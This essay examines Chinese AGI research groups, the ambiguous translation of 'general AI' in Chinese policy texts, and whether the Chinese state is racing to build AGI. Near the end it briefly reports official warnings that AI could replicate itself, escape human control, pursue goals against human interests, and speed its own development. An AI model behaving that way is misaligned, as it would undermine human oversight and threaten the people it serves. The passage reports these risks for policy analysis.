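# Chinese AGI research communities and their views on the path to human-level AI

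## Who works on human-level AI in China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several communities in China say they are working towards it. The best known are companies that train large language models, such as DeepSeek. Beijing also has a state-backed institute with AGI in its name. Teams in the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the universities base their approaches on the brain or on machines that move about in the physical world. These groups disagree about how to reach AGI, and they do not all define it the same way.

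### The terms

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) gives the usual definition of AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skill in most cognitive operations. Hannas, Chang and Chou work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. An AGI could do the desk work of both a tax lawyer and a bridge engineer about as well as they do, and could learn a third trade.

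General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task but need not reach human level. A chatbot that translates contracts and plans holidays is general-purpose AI. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose AI or human-level AI. For example, China Daily's *Briefly* (2025) reported a national "general artificial intelligence" contest in Hefei, but the track held there was for "AI+Metaverse" applications, which are general-purpose AI at most.

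Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people, often imagined as improving itself. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of the e-commerce group Alibaba, has described one way it might arrive, in which models act in the real world, learn from the results and keep improving until they surpass humans (quoted in Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Embodied AI*, 2025).

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to reason and act. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is an example. The network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Scaling means making models more capable by using more computation, data and parameters. For example, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) report in *China's Advanced AI Research* that Alibaba's research academy announced a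 model with a trillion parameters in June 2021 and one with ten trillion five months later. But parameter counts are only a crude guide to ability. Kimi K3, which unsettled Wall Street in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, fewer than the larger Alibaba model, according to Herald Business' *China's AI 'big four'*.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

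### The companies

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* describes how DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the fund's profits to buy more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect, which gave DeepSeek its computing power when it started in 2023. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019. Its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in July 2026 that the company would put its core resources into AGI for two years and deliberately slow its efforts to make money from apps. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, started in 2023, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2026 that it had about 300 people. MiniMax works on video, images and speech as well as text, and Sing Tao Headline's *国产AI「四大天王」崛起* (2026) reports that such products bring in over 40 percent of its income. MiniMax's founder,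 Yan Junjie, has told staff he will take no salary until the company reaches its AGI goals.

Three much larger firms fund this work from their other businesses. Alibaba's Qwen team builds the Tongyi Qianwen models, which Alibaba wants to turn into an open "Android for the AI era". Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, also quotes Wu calling AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, opened an AI laboratory in 2016, and the developers of its game-playing program Juewu described the program as a "seed" of general AI. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a research team called Seed. Mint's *The brains who powered China’s surprising AI leap* reports that ByteDance brought a researcher home from Google and within a year had a video generator that Hollywood studios now use.

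### BIGAI and BAAI

People often confuse two non-profit institutes in Beijing, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Both have close ties to Peking University, which adds to the confusion.

BAAI, the older of the two, opened on 14 November 2018 with the science minister and the mayor of Beijing in attendance, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). It describes itself as a hub between companies, universities and research institutes. It is best known for Wudao, a series of very large models. Xinhua Silk Road's *Beijing launches China's first super-large intelligent model system* (2021) reported the first version in March 2021, and the Beijing Municipal Government says the series has parameters on the scale of a trillion. BAAI also does brain-inspired research,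 and Hannas and colleagues classified it under that heading in 2022, but it matters here mainly as an early Chinese bet on scaling.

Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years, founded BIGAI in 2020 with support from the Beijing government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls it the only Chinese laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission. CSET's full study notes that BIGAI has chosen not to compete in building very large language models. Its slogan, "small data, big tasks," refers to agents, such as a virtual child called Tong Tong, that learn many things from little data. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI, according to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*.

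BAAI and BIGAI are easier to tell apart by their Chinese names than by their English acronyms. BAAI is called Zhiyuan (智源), while BIGAI's name includes *tongyong*, meaning "general". A news story about a trillion-parameter model is almost certainly about BAAI, and one about a virtual child is about BIGAI.

### The Academy, the universities and the provinces

The Institute of Automation, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in Beijing in 1956, works on large models and the brain. Its researchers map connections between brain regions and have built Zidong Taichu, a model with 100 billion parameters that handles several kinds of input besides text. Hannas, Chang and Chou count two main state-funded AGI blocs in China: the Institute of Automation with the Academy's university, and BIGAI with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

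Peking University shares staff and research with BIGAI. Tsinghua does too, but its larger contribution may be educating company founders. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, set up an elite computer science class there in 2005, and Tsinghua graduates are now at most of the companies above. Shanghai Jiao Tong University also has an AGI institute. The university's *Institute of Artificial General Intelligence* states the aim as "human-level generalization", so "AGI" clearly has its strong meaning there.

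Institutes outside Beijing and Shanghai vary more in how much they focus on AGI. Wuhan has an institute from each state bloc in the same development zone: Wuhan AI Research, which the Institute of Automation has led since December 2021, and a Peking University institute dating from November 2022, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist. In Hefei, the Academy and Anhui province jointly founded the Anhui Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which the University of Science and Technology of China manages, according to China Daily's *Anhui Institute of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It covers basic research and applied technology and makes no special claim to AGI. The Chongqing General AI Institute does more applied work than its name suggests. For example, the news site iChongqing reports that it links its models to what local carmakers need for intelligent driving.

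### How people move between them

In 2018 the government cleared the way for researchers at state institutes and universities to start companies. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, spun Zhipu out of his laboratory the next year. He also kept working in the public sector, leading the development of BAAI's Wudao, which came out in 2021. Yang Zhilin studied under Tang at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to help with Tang's research and then founded Moonshot. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, notes that a number of Wudao researchers now lead AI start-ups.

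Yan Junjie of MiniMax earned his doctorate at the Institute of Automation and then held a research post at Tsinghua. Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates who had worked at OpenAI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, is an exception. He has a degree from Zhejiang University and never studied abroad, but he did talk with Tang that year.

The companies are private, but public institutions trained most of their founders, and BAAI gave some of their researchers an early chance to build a very large model. Careers like these spread know-how between the groups, but they are weak evidence that anyone coordinates the groups.

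### A short chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tang Jie joins Tsinghua's computer science department | CNA |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims at world leadership by 2030 | Hannas and colleagues |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping convenes the Politburo for a study session on AI | Johnson |
| November 2018 | BAAI opens | Peking University |
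| 2019 | Tang co-founds Zhipu | CNA |
| 2020 | Zhu Songchun founds BIGAI | Johnson |
| March 2021 | BAAI launches Wudao 1.0 | Xinhua Silk Road |
| May 2023 | Beijing's city government issues measures to promote general AI | Johnson |
| 2023 | Liang founds DeepSeek and Yang founds Moonshot | CNA |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and American share prices briefly drop | Mint |
| April 2025 | Xi addresses a second Politburo session on AI | Johnson |
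| August 2025 | The State Council sets out the AI+ initiative, a programme to put AI to use in every sector | Johnson |
| January 2026 | Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong | Herald Business and Mint |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 | CNA |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3; Tang announces Zhipu's two-year push for AGI | CNA |

### What the evidence can show

Policy texts are good evidence of what officials want to fund and how they want their plans to look, but not of what happens in a laboratory. The double meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng* also makes it easy to read too much into them. Johnson concludes from these texts that AGI is a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that China's strategy puts long-term development first.

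What founders say in interviews and letters to staff may be influenced by their need to keep investors interested. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun describes most company people who talk about AGI as entrepreneurs using the term to raise funds, though he is hardly neutral, since he runs an institute that depends on public money for a different approach. Geopolitechs adds that company figures' statements about AGI are often personal views, because many companies have no agreed definition of it. Yan's promise to forgo his salary is slightly stronger evidence of his commitment than words alone, because it costs him money, but it doesn't specify what would count as reaching the goal.

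For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET identified 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen topics it considered steps towards AGI, such as memory, reasoning and learning from few examples, after excluding thousands of routine applied papers. Peking University accounts for 153, the Institute of Automation for 152, Tsinghua for 139 and BIGAI for 39. This is decent evidence that many people in China work on these problems and that they cluster in Beijing. CSET's figure for this cluster, 70 percent of papers from five institutions, is less reliable because it simply adds the five totals, and so appears to count a paper twice if it has authors at two of them. CSET also acknowledges that expert opinion decided which papers qualified and that outsiders cannot reproduce those choices. The search did not focus on language models, so the count is of little use for judging the companies.

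Lists of institutions also go out of date quickly. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues named the ten main institutions on the mainstream computing path, including Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Zhipu and MiniMax were not on the list, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet. Four years later, the Hong Kong press was profiling the founders of those four companies as the leaders of the Chinese industry.

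Surveys, unlike interviews, can be used to ask many researchers the same question at once. The answers depend on who replies and how the question is worded. For example, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is different from asking when a model will pass most exams. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, allow a direct comparison between Chinese and American models. However, they cover only the models that testers can access, and developers can tune a model to a well-known test. Benchmarks built for language models are also of little use for measuring the progress of an agent like Tong Tong.

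Much of the English-language analysis comes from Washington institutions that advise on competition with China, including CSET and the Jamestown Foundation. CSET's lead analyst on this subject, William Hannas, was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, and Johnson is a senior fellow at Jamestown. These analysts read Chinese documents that few other Western writers use, and the map above would be much less complete without them. But their reports tend to end with advice to the American government, often to spend more on watching Chinese technology, and a finding that China is racing for AGI strengthens that advice. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the link between general AI and human-level intelligence and looked for "broadly capable" AI instead. By 2025 Hannas, Chang and Chou were writing of a race to AGI in the human-level sense. Papers and declarations collected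 under the earlier definition do not automatically support that claim.

MERICS (2026), from a China research institute in Berlin, has a different emphasis. It lists growth, economic and military power, and "possibly" AGI among the benefits that Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI. An essay in the US journal American Affairs complains that Americans rarely measure their own performance by the categories China chooses to emphasise. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 study of embodied AI that a few analysts who read Chinese, plus the occasional goodwill visit, can offer only "a fractional view" of the country's progress.

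## What Chinese policy documents mean by general AI

Much of the dispute over whether the Chinese government wants AGI stems from different translations of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *tongyong* can mean "general" or "all-purpose". An English translator has to pick one meaning, and the wrong choice can make a line about chatbots read like a national AGI goal, or the reverse.

### Two meanings and a test

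Chinese scholars recognize that "general AI" has more than one meaning. Yan Hongxiu's essay on the word "general", *论通用人工智能之“通”*, distinguishes AI that is general because it isn't limited to a single field from AI that is general because it resembles human intelligence. Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complicated faces of general AI"), finds no consistent definition in technical writing and advises policymakers to weigh the competing uses carefully. As late as August 2026, an article in a Chinese computing magazine, *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, began by sorting through the academic definitions.

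William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the ambiguity is a distraction. In an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat, they said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese term and the English "AGI" used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also noted that Ben Goertzel, an American researcher, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. But a ministry using the term years later may not mean it in the original sense, and the term is still ambiguous when officials omit the "(AGI)" that some researchers add.

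In most documents, the way a passage describes "general AI" helps show what the term means. It means AGI if the passage describes a system that must match or exceed people across most tasks. It means general-purpose AI if the passage contrasts it with specialised AI (专用人工智能), or mentions only large models, datasets and applications in hospitals and factories. A mention without any such description could mean either. A human-level goal set for another technology elsewhere in the document does not show that "general AI" means AGI.

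Two cases from 2025 show that Chinese speakers can make clear which sense of "general" they mean. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) reports that Alibaba's Wu Yongming defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities (具备人类通用认知能力). This is the usual sense of the term. In June 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). Johnson cites this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but *tongyong* ("general") here only means "not industry-specific".

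The test works only on what drafters wrote down. An official may have human-level AI in mind and still write about datasets.

### The 2017 plan

The term occurs once in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation AI Development Plan. It is in the last item in a list of research topics under "big data intelligence theory", one of eight theories in a box: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Chan translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The clumsy phrase "common AI" shows that translators at the time did not take the term to mean AGI. *Tongyong* also appears elsewhere in the plan in "general hybrid computing architecture" (通用混合计算架构), where it can only mean general-purpose.

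In the plan, the State Council did set a goal of building systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" (接近或超过人类智能水平). But that goal belongs to "hybrid enhanced intelligence", in which people and machines work together, and its research topics start with keeping "the human in the loop" (人在回路). A person working with a machine could outperform a person working alone even if the machine could not do so by itself.

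The phrase in the 2017 plan is an entry in a research list, but Johnson reads more into it, writing that the plan "defines" new-generation AI to include general AI models. Johnson pairs it with another phrase, "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力), from a separate passage on machine learning. In that field, generalisation usually means that a model works on examples it did not see in training, as a good spam filter does. Later in the same article, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using 通用人工智能 by name, which contradicts the earlier quotation.

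The 2017 plan's targets for 2030 include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but not general AI. This suggests that general AI was not a priority for the drafters, and that they used the phrase to mean general-purpose AI or, at most, to express a vague theoretical interest in something broader.

### The Politburo and People's Daily in 2023

The official summary of the Politburo's April 2023 meeting, held a few months after ChatGPT came out, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and an "innovation ecosystem" for it. The Politburo is the Communist Party's highest decision-making body after its Standing Committee. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology that translated the summary, says this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term "artificial general intelligence".

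The summary of the Politburo's private discussion did not define general AI, so people can only guess at the meaning from context. In early 2025, ChinaTalk set out the arguments as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer reasons that everyone was discussing AGI in the spring when the Politburo met, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI too. The Skeptic thinks they mostly had language models in mind.

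China's party press often explains terse statements from the leadership. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran an article that referred to it, called "Focusing on General AI Development" (重视通用人工智能发展). Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both cite the article as proof that the leaders meant general-purpose AI, and its opening supports them. It divides AI into specialised systems, which do one task with one set of algorithms, and general ones. A general system can take in text, images and speech, recall related experience when given a new task, and solve the problem creatively.

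The same passage, however, says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "like a person" (像人一样). Strong AI is an older name for human-level AI, and leading Chinese researchers use it that way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the Chinese for "strong AI" and the English "AGI" as synonyms. They warn that it could pose major security risks to humanity, partly because it might develop an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. Their co-authors include Huang Tiejun, BAAI's first dean, and Gao Wen, a senior government adviser.

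The People's Daily article therefore gives some support to both meanings. Unlike the 2017 wording, it compares general AI with people. But the comparison concerns how a system learns and carries knowledge from one task to another, and the article sets no standard for how well the system must perform. A system that drew inferences only as well as a ten-year-old could fit the description. The writer seems to have had AGI in mind, but without the performance threshold that the strict sense requires. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that the article described general AI as still in its "early stages", which fits either meaning.

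### Beijing and Anhui

The following month, Beijing's city government used the term in the title of its Several Measures for Promoting the Innovation and Development of General Artificial Intelligence in Beijing (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施). According to Johnson, the city planned to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open datasets for training, and pay for research on large-model algorithms. It also wanted to use general AI in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Johnson calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan finds that the document's use of the term "hardly differs from discussions of regular AI".

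Chan's argument is more convincing for most of the measures, since training data and hospital software have no special connection with human-level AI. But it is harder to explain why the city also wanted to "explore new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. If general AI just meant the large models the city was already supporting, there would be little reason to look for new paths to it. The city was also backing BIGAI, whose task was to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. So the city's officials could have had the strong meaning in mind, even if most of what they wrote did not depend on it.

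Anhui province, west of Shanghai, had a Three-Year Action Plan for General AI Innovation and Development for 2023 to 2025. Johnson links it to a national contest for general AI applications that the province co-hosted in the city of Wuhu. More than 300 teams took part. Winners could get financing, publicity and, if they set up in Anhui, provincial subsidies that sometimes ran to millions of dollars. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest in December 2023, with over 120 companies, and opened a centre for combining general AI with industry.

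These contests are good evidence that "general AI" means general-purpose AI. A team can only enter an application it can build now, and a province that pays winners to move in is trying to attract businesses. ChinaTalk's Believer replies that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also have research plans that go beyond language models, including brain-inspired AI and models that reason about causes. That is a fair point about the research sections, but as the Skeptic observes, the applications in the same plans are health care, public services, city management and self-driving cars.

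### Gao Wen and strong AI

The clearest reference to human-level AI in the party press came from a scientist. On 24 February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, People's Daily published *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* by Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on AGI risks. Gao wrote that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" (ChinaTalk's translation). Weak AI is AI for particular tasks. Judging by the 2021 paper, Gao almost certainly used "strong AI" to mean AGI.

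ChinaTalk's Believer reads this, together with the article's line about AI as the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" (大国竞争的战略制高点), as the language of an AGI race. In the Chinese text on the website Laoyaoba, though, that line is about AI as a whole, which Gao describes as a driver of industrial change. Gao also uses *tongyong* there in its everyday sense, writing that AI has the typical features of a general-purpose technology (典型通用技术特征), the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread into every industry.

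Gao had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, and the article appeared in a series on studying Xi's thought. As a signed article, it does not commit any ministry to anything. But it shows that the Party's newspaper was willing to print the view that AI is on its way to the human level, as long as the author gave no date.

### Shanghai, Xi and the AI+ opinions in 2025

In April 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission published what Johnson translates as a Notice on New Generation AGI Innovation "Challenge and Leadership" Work. It covers embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. "Scientific intelligence" is the application of AI to research, and "spatial intelligence" is an ability that a warehouse robot needs. The list makes general AI look like a broad label for the areas the city wanted to fund next. Johnson's account of the notice mentions no human-level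 standard.

Days later Xi addressed the Politburo's second study session on AI. He urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势) and called for hardware and software that China controls itself. Chan points out that Xi did not mention AGI. Johnson nevertheless reads the session as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. Johnson argues that the 2017 plan included generalisable intelligence under the heading "new-generation AI", that the Party has kept that vocabulary, and that Xi was speaking soon after DeepSeek had shown what Chinese models could do.

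Under this argument, almost any speech on AI would count as an endorsement of AGI. If "new-generation AI" always includes AGI, a leader's failure to name AGI can never be evidence against the theory. The more natural conclusion is that in April 2025 Xi wanted China to lead in AI and said nothing in public about human-level AI.

The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, raise the same difficulty. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in them. Their targets concern the spread of existing AI through the economy. More than 70 percent of potential users should have adopted new intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" (智能经济和智能社会).

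Johnson argues that by building this economy on agents and large models, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". "Applied AGI" is Johnson's own label. If the agents in the 2027 target were AGI, the State Council would be expecting most of the target's intended users to have human-level AI by the end of next year, and nothing else in the targets suggests that it expects this.

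### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which sets policy up to 2030, mentions general AI in a section on models and algorithms. The section encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then adds the phrase "explore development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

China specialists immediately disagreed about how to translate it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute took it to mean exploring the development of AGI. In the same forum, the writer Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose AI" and noted that the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention the subject. Costigan inferred that Beijing sees it as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter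 AI Safety in China, used "AGI" with the caveat that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations.

*What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the line the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 phrase uses the same Chinese term, so this is true only if the term meant something else then.

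The surrounding wording gives some support to Costigan. The sentence on general AI does not refer to human ability, and the next sentence is about developing "general large models and industry-specific models" together (通用大模型和行业专用模型), the pairing the industry ministry had used in June 2025. Elsewhere the drafters distinguish *tongyong* quantum computers from special-purpose ones.

There is also an argument for the stronger meaning, based on the verbs. The drafters want officials to "promote" (推动) general large models, which already exist, but only to "explore" paths for general AI. If the two were the same thing, the second instruction would be pointless. Costigan calls the phrase about general AI as close to AGI as the plan gets, but overlooks a related phrase in a box on frontier research. Under brain science, the drafters want to "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (构建类脑通用智能系统).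 "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", but this goal shares an entry with the prevention and treatment of brain diseases. The box's separate entry for AI lists chips, software, model architectures and safety, but not general AI.

So the phrase in the main text probably refers to something more advanced than today's models, which may or may not be human-level AI. It is easier to judge how much the government wants it. Trivium China thinks "explore" shows that Beijing is not convinced scaling is the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Chinese planners use this verb to commit themselves to looking into something, and the drafters also use it for introducing spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren (探索推行中小学生春秋假).

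### Johnson's reading and Chan's

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, argued that since 2017 AGI has "steadily moved from implicit objective to explicit policy goal". Chan, who writes the newsletter *High Capacity*, argued in February 2026 that Chinese policymakers mention AGI in passing and usually mean something close to ordinary AI by it.

The main disagreement is over how to interpret the documents' emphasis on applications. Johnson holds that frontier research and diffusion are "inseparable pillars" of one strategy, in which useful products pay for and justify AGI work. On that view, a document about factories and hospitals can still be part of an AGI policy. Chan takes the emphasis at face value, arguing that Beijing writes about factories and hospitals because it regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like the internet, and has long made plans to spread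 such technologies. Chan acknowledges that some state bodies talk about AGI, including a think tank under the industry ministry, and argues that this openness makes a secret programme less likely.

Sorting the documents by their wording gives Chan most of them.

| Document | What goes with the term | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | One research topic on mathematical models | Chan |
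| April 2023 Politburo summary | No definition | Johnson on prominence, neither on meaning |
| 2023 People's Daily article | Contrast with specialised AI, but also "strong AI" and "like a person" | Both |
| Beijing measures, May 2023 | Large models, data and applications, plus "new paths" | Mostly Chan |
| Anhui plan, 2023–2025 | Application contests and subsidies | Chan |
| Gao Wen's article, February 2025 | Move from weak to strong AI | Johnson, though it is not policy |
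| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Five fields of research and application | Mostly Chan |
| Xi's Politburo session, April 2025 | Term absent | Chan |
| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Term absent; adoption targets | Chan |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Explore development paths" | Johnson on meaning, Chan on priority |

The sequence also doesn't fit Johnson's description of a "steady" rise. The term appeared in 2017, reached the Politburo in 2023, and spread through local plans, but was then absent from both of the most important national texts of 2025. This gap came in the year after DeepSeek's R1, when Johnson believes the leadership came to see AGI as realistic. The local plans do show that the term became more popular, but a province would have reason to use a fashionable term for a contest meant to attract companies.

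Chan's reading is weaker in claiming that "general AI" is almost interchangeable with "AI". The claim fits the Anhui contests, but it doesn't fit Beijing's search for new paths or the People's Daily article, where the passage Chan quotes includes the words "strong AI".

Neither Johnson nor Chan had seen the Five-Year Plan, and its wording changes the case a little. AI Safety in China notes that five-year plans influence budgets and officials' incentives, so the term "general AI" now has a higher status than in any of the local documents. One commenter on an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, argued that the plan would therefore commit state resources in a way that the 2017 document had not. Chan's claim that AGI is missing from recent national policy now depends on how the term is translated. The plan also distinguishes exploring general AI from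 promoting general models, which makes it harder to defend the claim that the two terms are "almost interchangeable".

The plan's reference to general AI is still a "passing mention", half a sentence with no date, budget or measure of success. In 2025 Johnson predicted more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of agents, but the line on general AI contains no target. AI Safety in China found that much of the plan's other AI wording came almost verbatim from the AI+ opinions.

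Local governments have since started to write their own versions, which give some idea of the national goals officials expect to be held accountable for. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), dated 31 July, sets headline goals for 2030 that include a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 percent for new AI devices and agents. The adoption goal matches the target in the AI+ opinions.

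## Is the Chinese state racing to build AGI?

Many Americans who work on AI believe their country cannot slow down because China would not. Thompson (2026) repeatedly heard this argument from people in the industry who admitted they were not experts on China, and asked a dozen specialists about it for *How China Thinks About AI*. People who say China is racing seldom explain what would count as a race.

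Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a view common in Washington that the United States and China are in a decisive race for AGI, and that whoever finishes first wins a permanent strategic advantage. For the Chinese state to be in such a race, its leaders would have to think that AGI is attainable within years and that the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage. They would also have to concentrate money and computing power on it, and accept losses elsewhere to get it sooner. A government could meet none of these four conditions and still compete fiercely with the United States over AI, for instance by subsidising factory robots to win export markets.

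By this standard, the public evidence up to December 2026 does not show a race, though that evidence is less one-sided than it was a year earlier.

Hannas and colleagues made the opposite case most directly in May 2025, writing that DeepSeek's emergence confirmed that China and the United States were racing to build AGI, and that China's national government shared DeepSeek's goal. Johnson called the race a contest between political systems. A month after the CSET paper, the RAND Corporation report *Full Stack*, by Chan, Smith and colleagues, found that some Chinese companies were focused on winning a race to AGI but that policymakers were not. Chan (2026) repeated the point about policymakers to a congressional committee in April 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that the only race to AGI was between American companies.

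DeepSeek was poor evidence about the government's goals. ChinaTalk notes that the company still had no outside investors in early 2025, so its success showed what a private founder wanted and could do.

### Whether leaders expect AGI soon

ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic in its staged debate, partly because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI within a few years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke similarly reported that most of the policymakers' influential advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. Chan adds that policy documents give dates for the adoption of AI but not for a sudden leap in its abilities.

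Officials' safety warnings are the best evidence that they take human-level AI seriously. The national cyberspace regulator wrote in a 2025 framework that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", replicate itself and compete with humanity for control (quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026). Xi Jinping told a national AI conference in July 2026 that people must always keep AI under control. In mid-November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

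ChinaTalk's Believer had already argued in 2025 that nobody worries about extinction from a technology they don't believe in. That is true, but people also prepare for risks they don't expect soon, and the regulator wrote of what might happen "in the future" without giving a date. Some readers also took the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, he says that the Chinese government treats AI as something like electricity or the car, which regulation can manage, and not as a "god-in-a-box". But he says that recent jumps in ability, and the pace at which AI is automating its own development, have moved the subject up the government's list of priorities.

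Leaders therefore probably find human-level AI more plausible than they did when ChinaTalk staged its debate, but none of these statements shows that they expect it soon.

### Whether they think coming first is decisive

China's leadership cares a great deal about AI. Xi called it a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition as early as 2018, in a speech that Johnson quotes. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called it the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, Mint reports. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology the leadership cares about most.

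A government can think AI matters without thinking that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. Sheehan contrasts the Chinese view with that of the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has said that it is all over if the United States loses AI to China. On Bessent's view, a Chinese superintelligence could wreck American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient. Even Johnson quotes no Chinese leader saying anything comparable.

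Chan argues that the winner-take-all view is largely missing from Chinese discussion, where people seem to expect that China could catch up quickly even if the US built AGI first. At a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that once someone has proved a technical path, Chinese teams can copy it fast and sometimes do better, as they had with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, made the same point about the internet. Neither speaks for the government, but anyone who shares their view has a reason not to race even if AGI is close, since the country that goes first has to spend time and money on approaches that fail.

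Catching up could be harder in AI than in electric cars, because an AI that could do AI research might help design its successor and widen its owner's lead faster than anyone could copy it. This is the main reason many Americans think coming first could be decisive. Chinese company leaders have started to talk openly about such self-improvement, so officials may come to share the worry.

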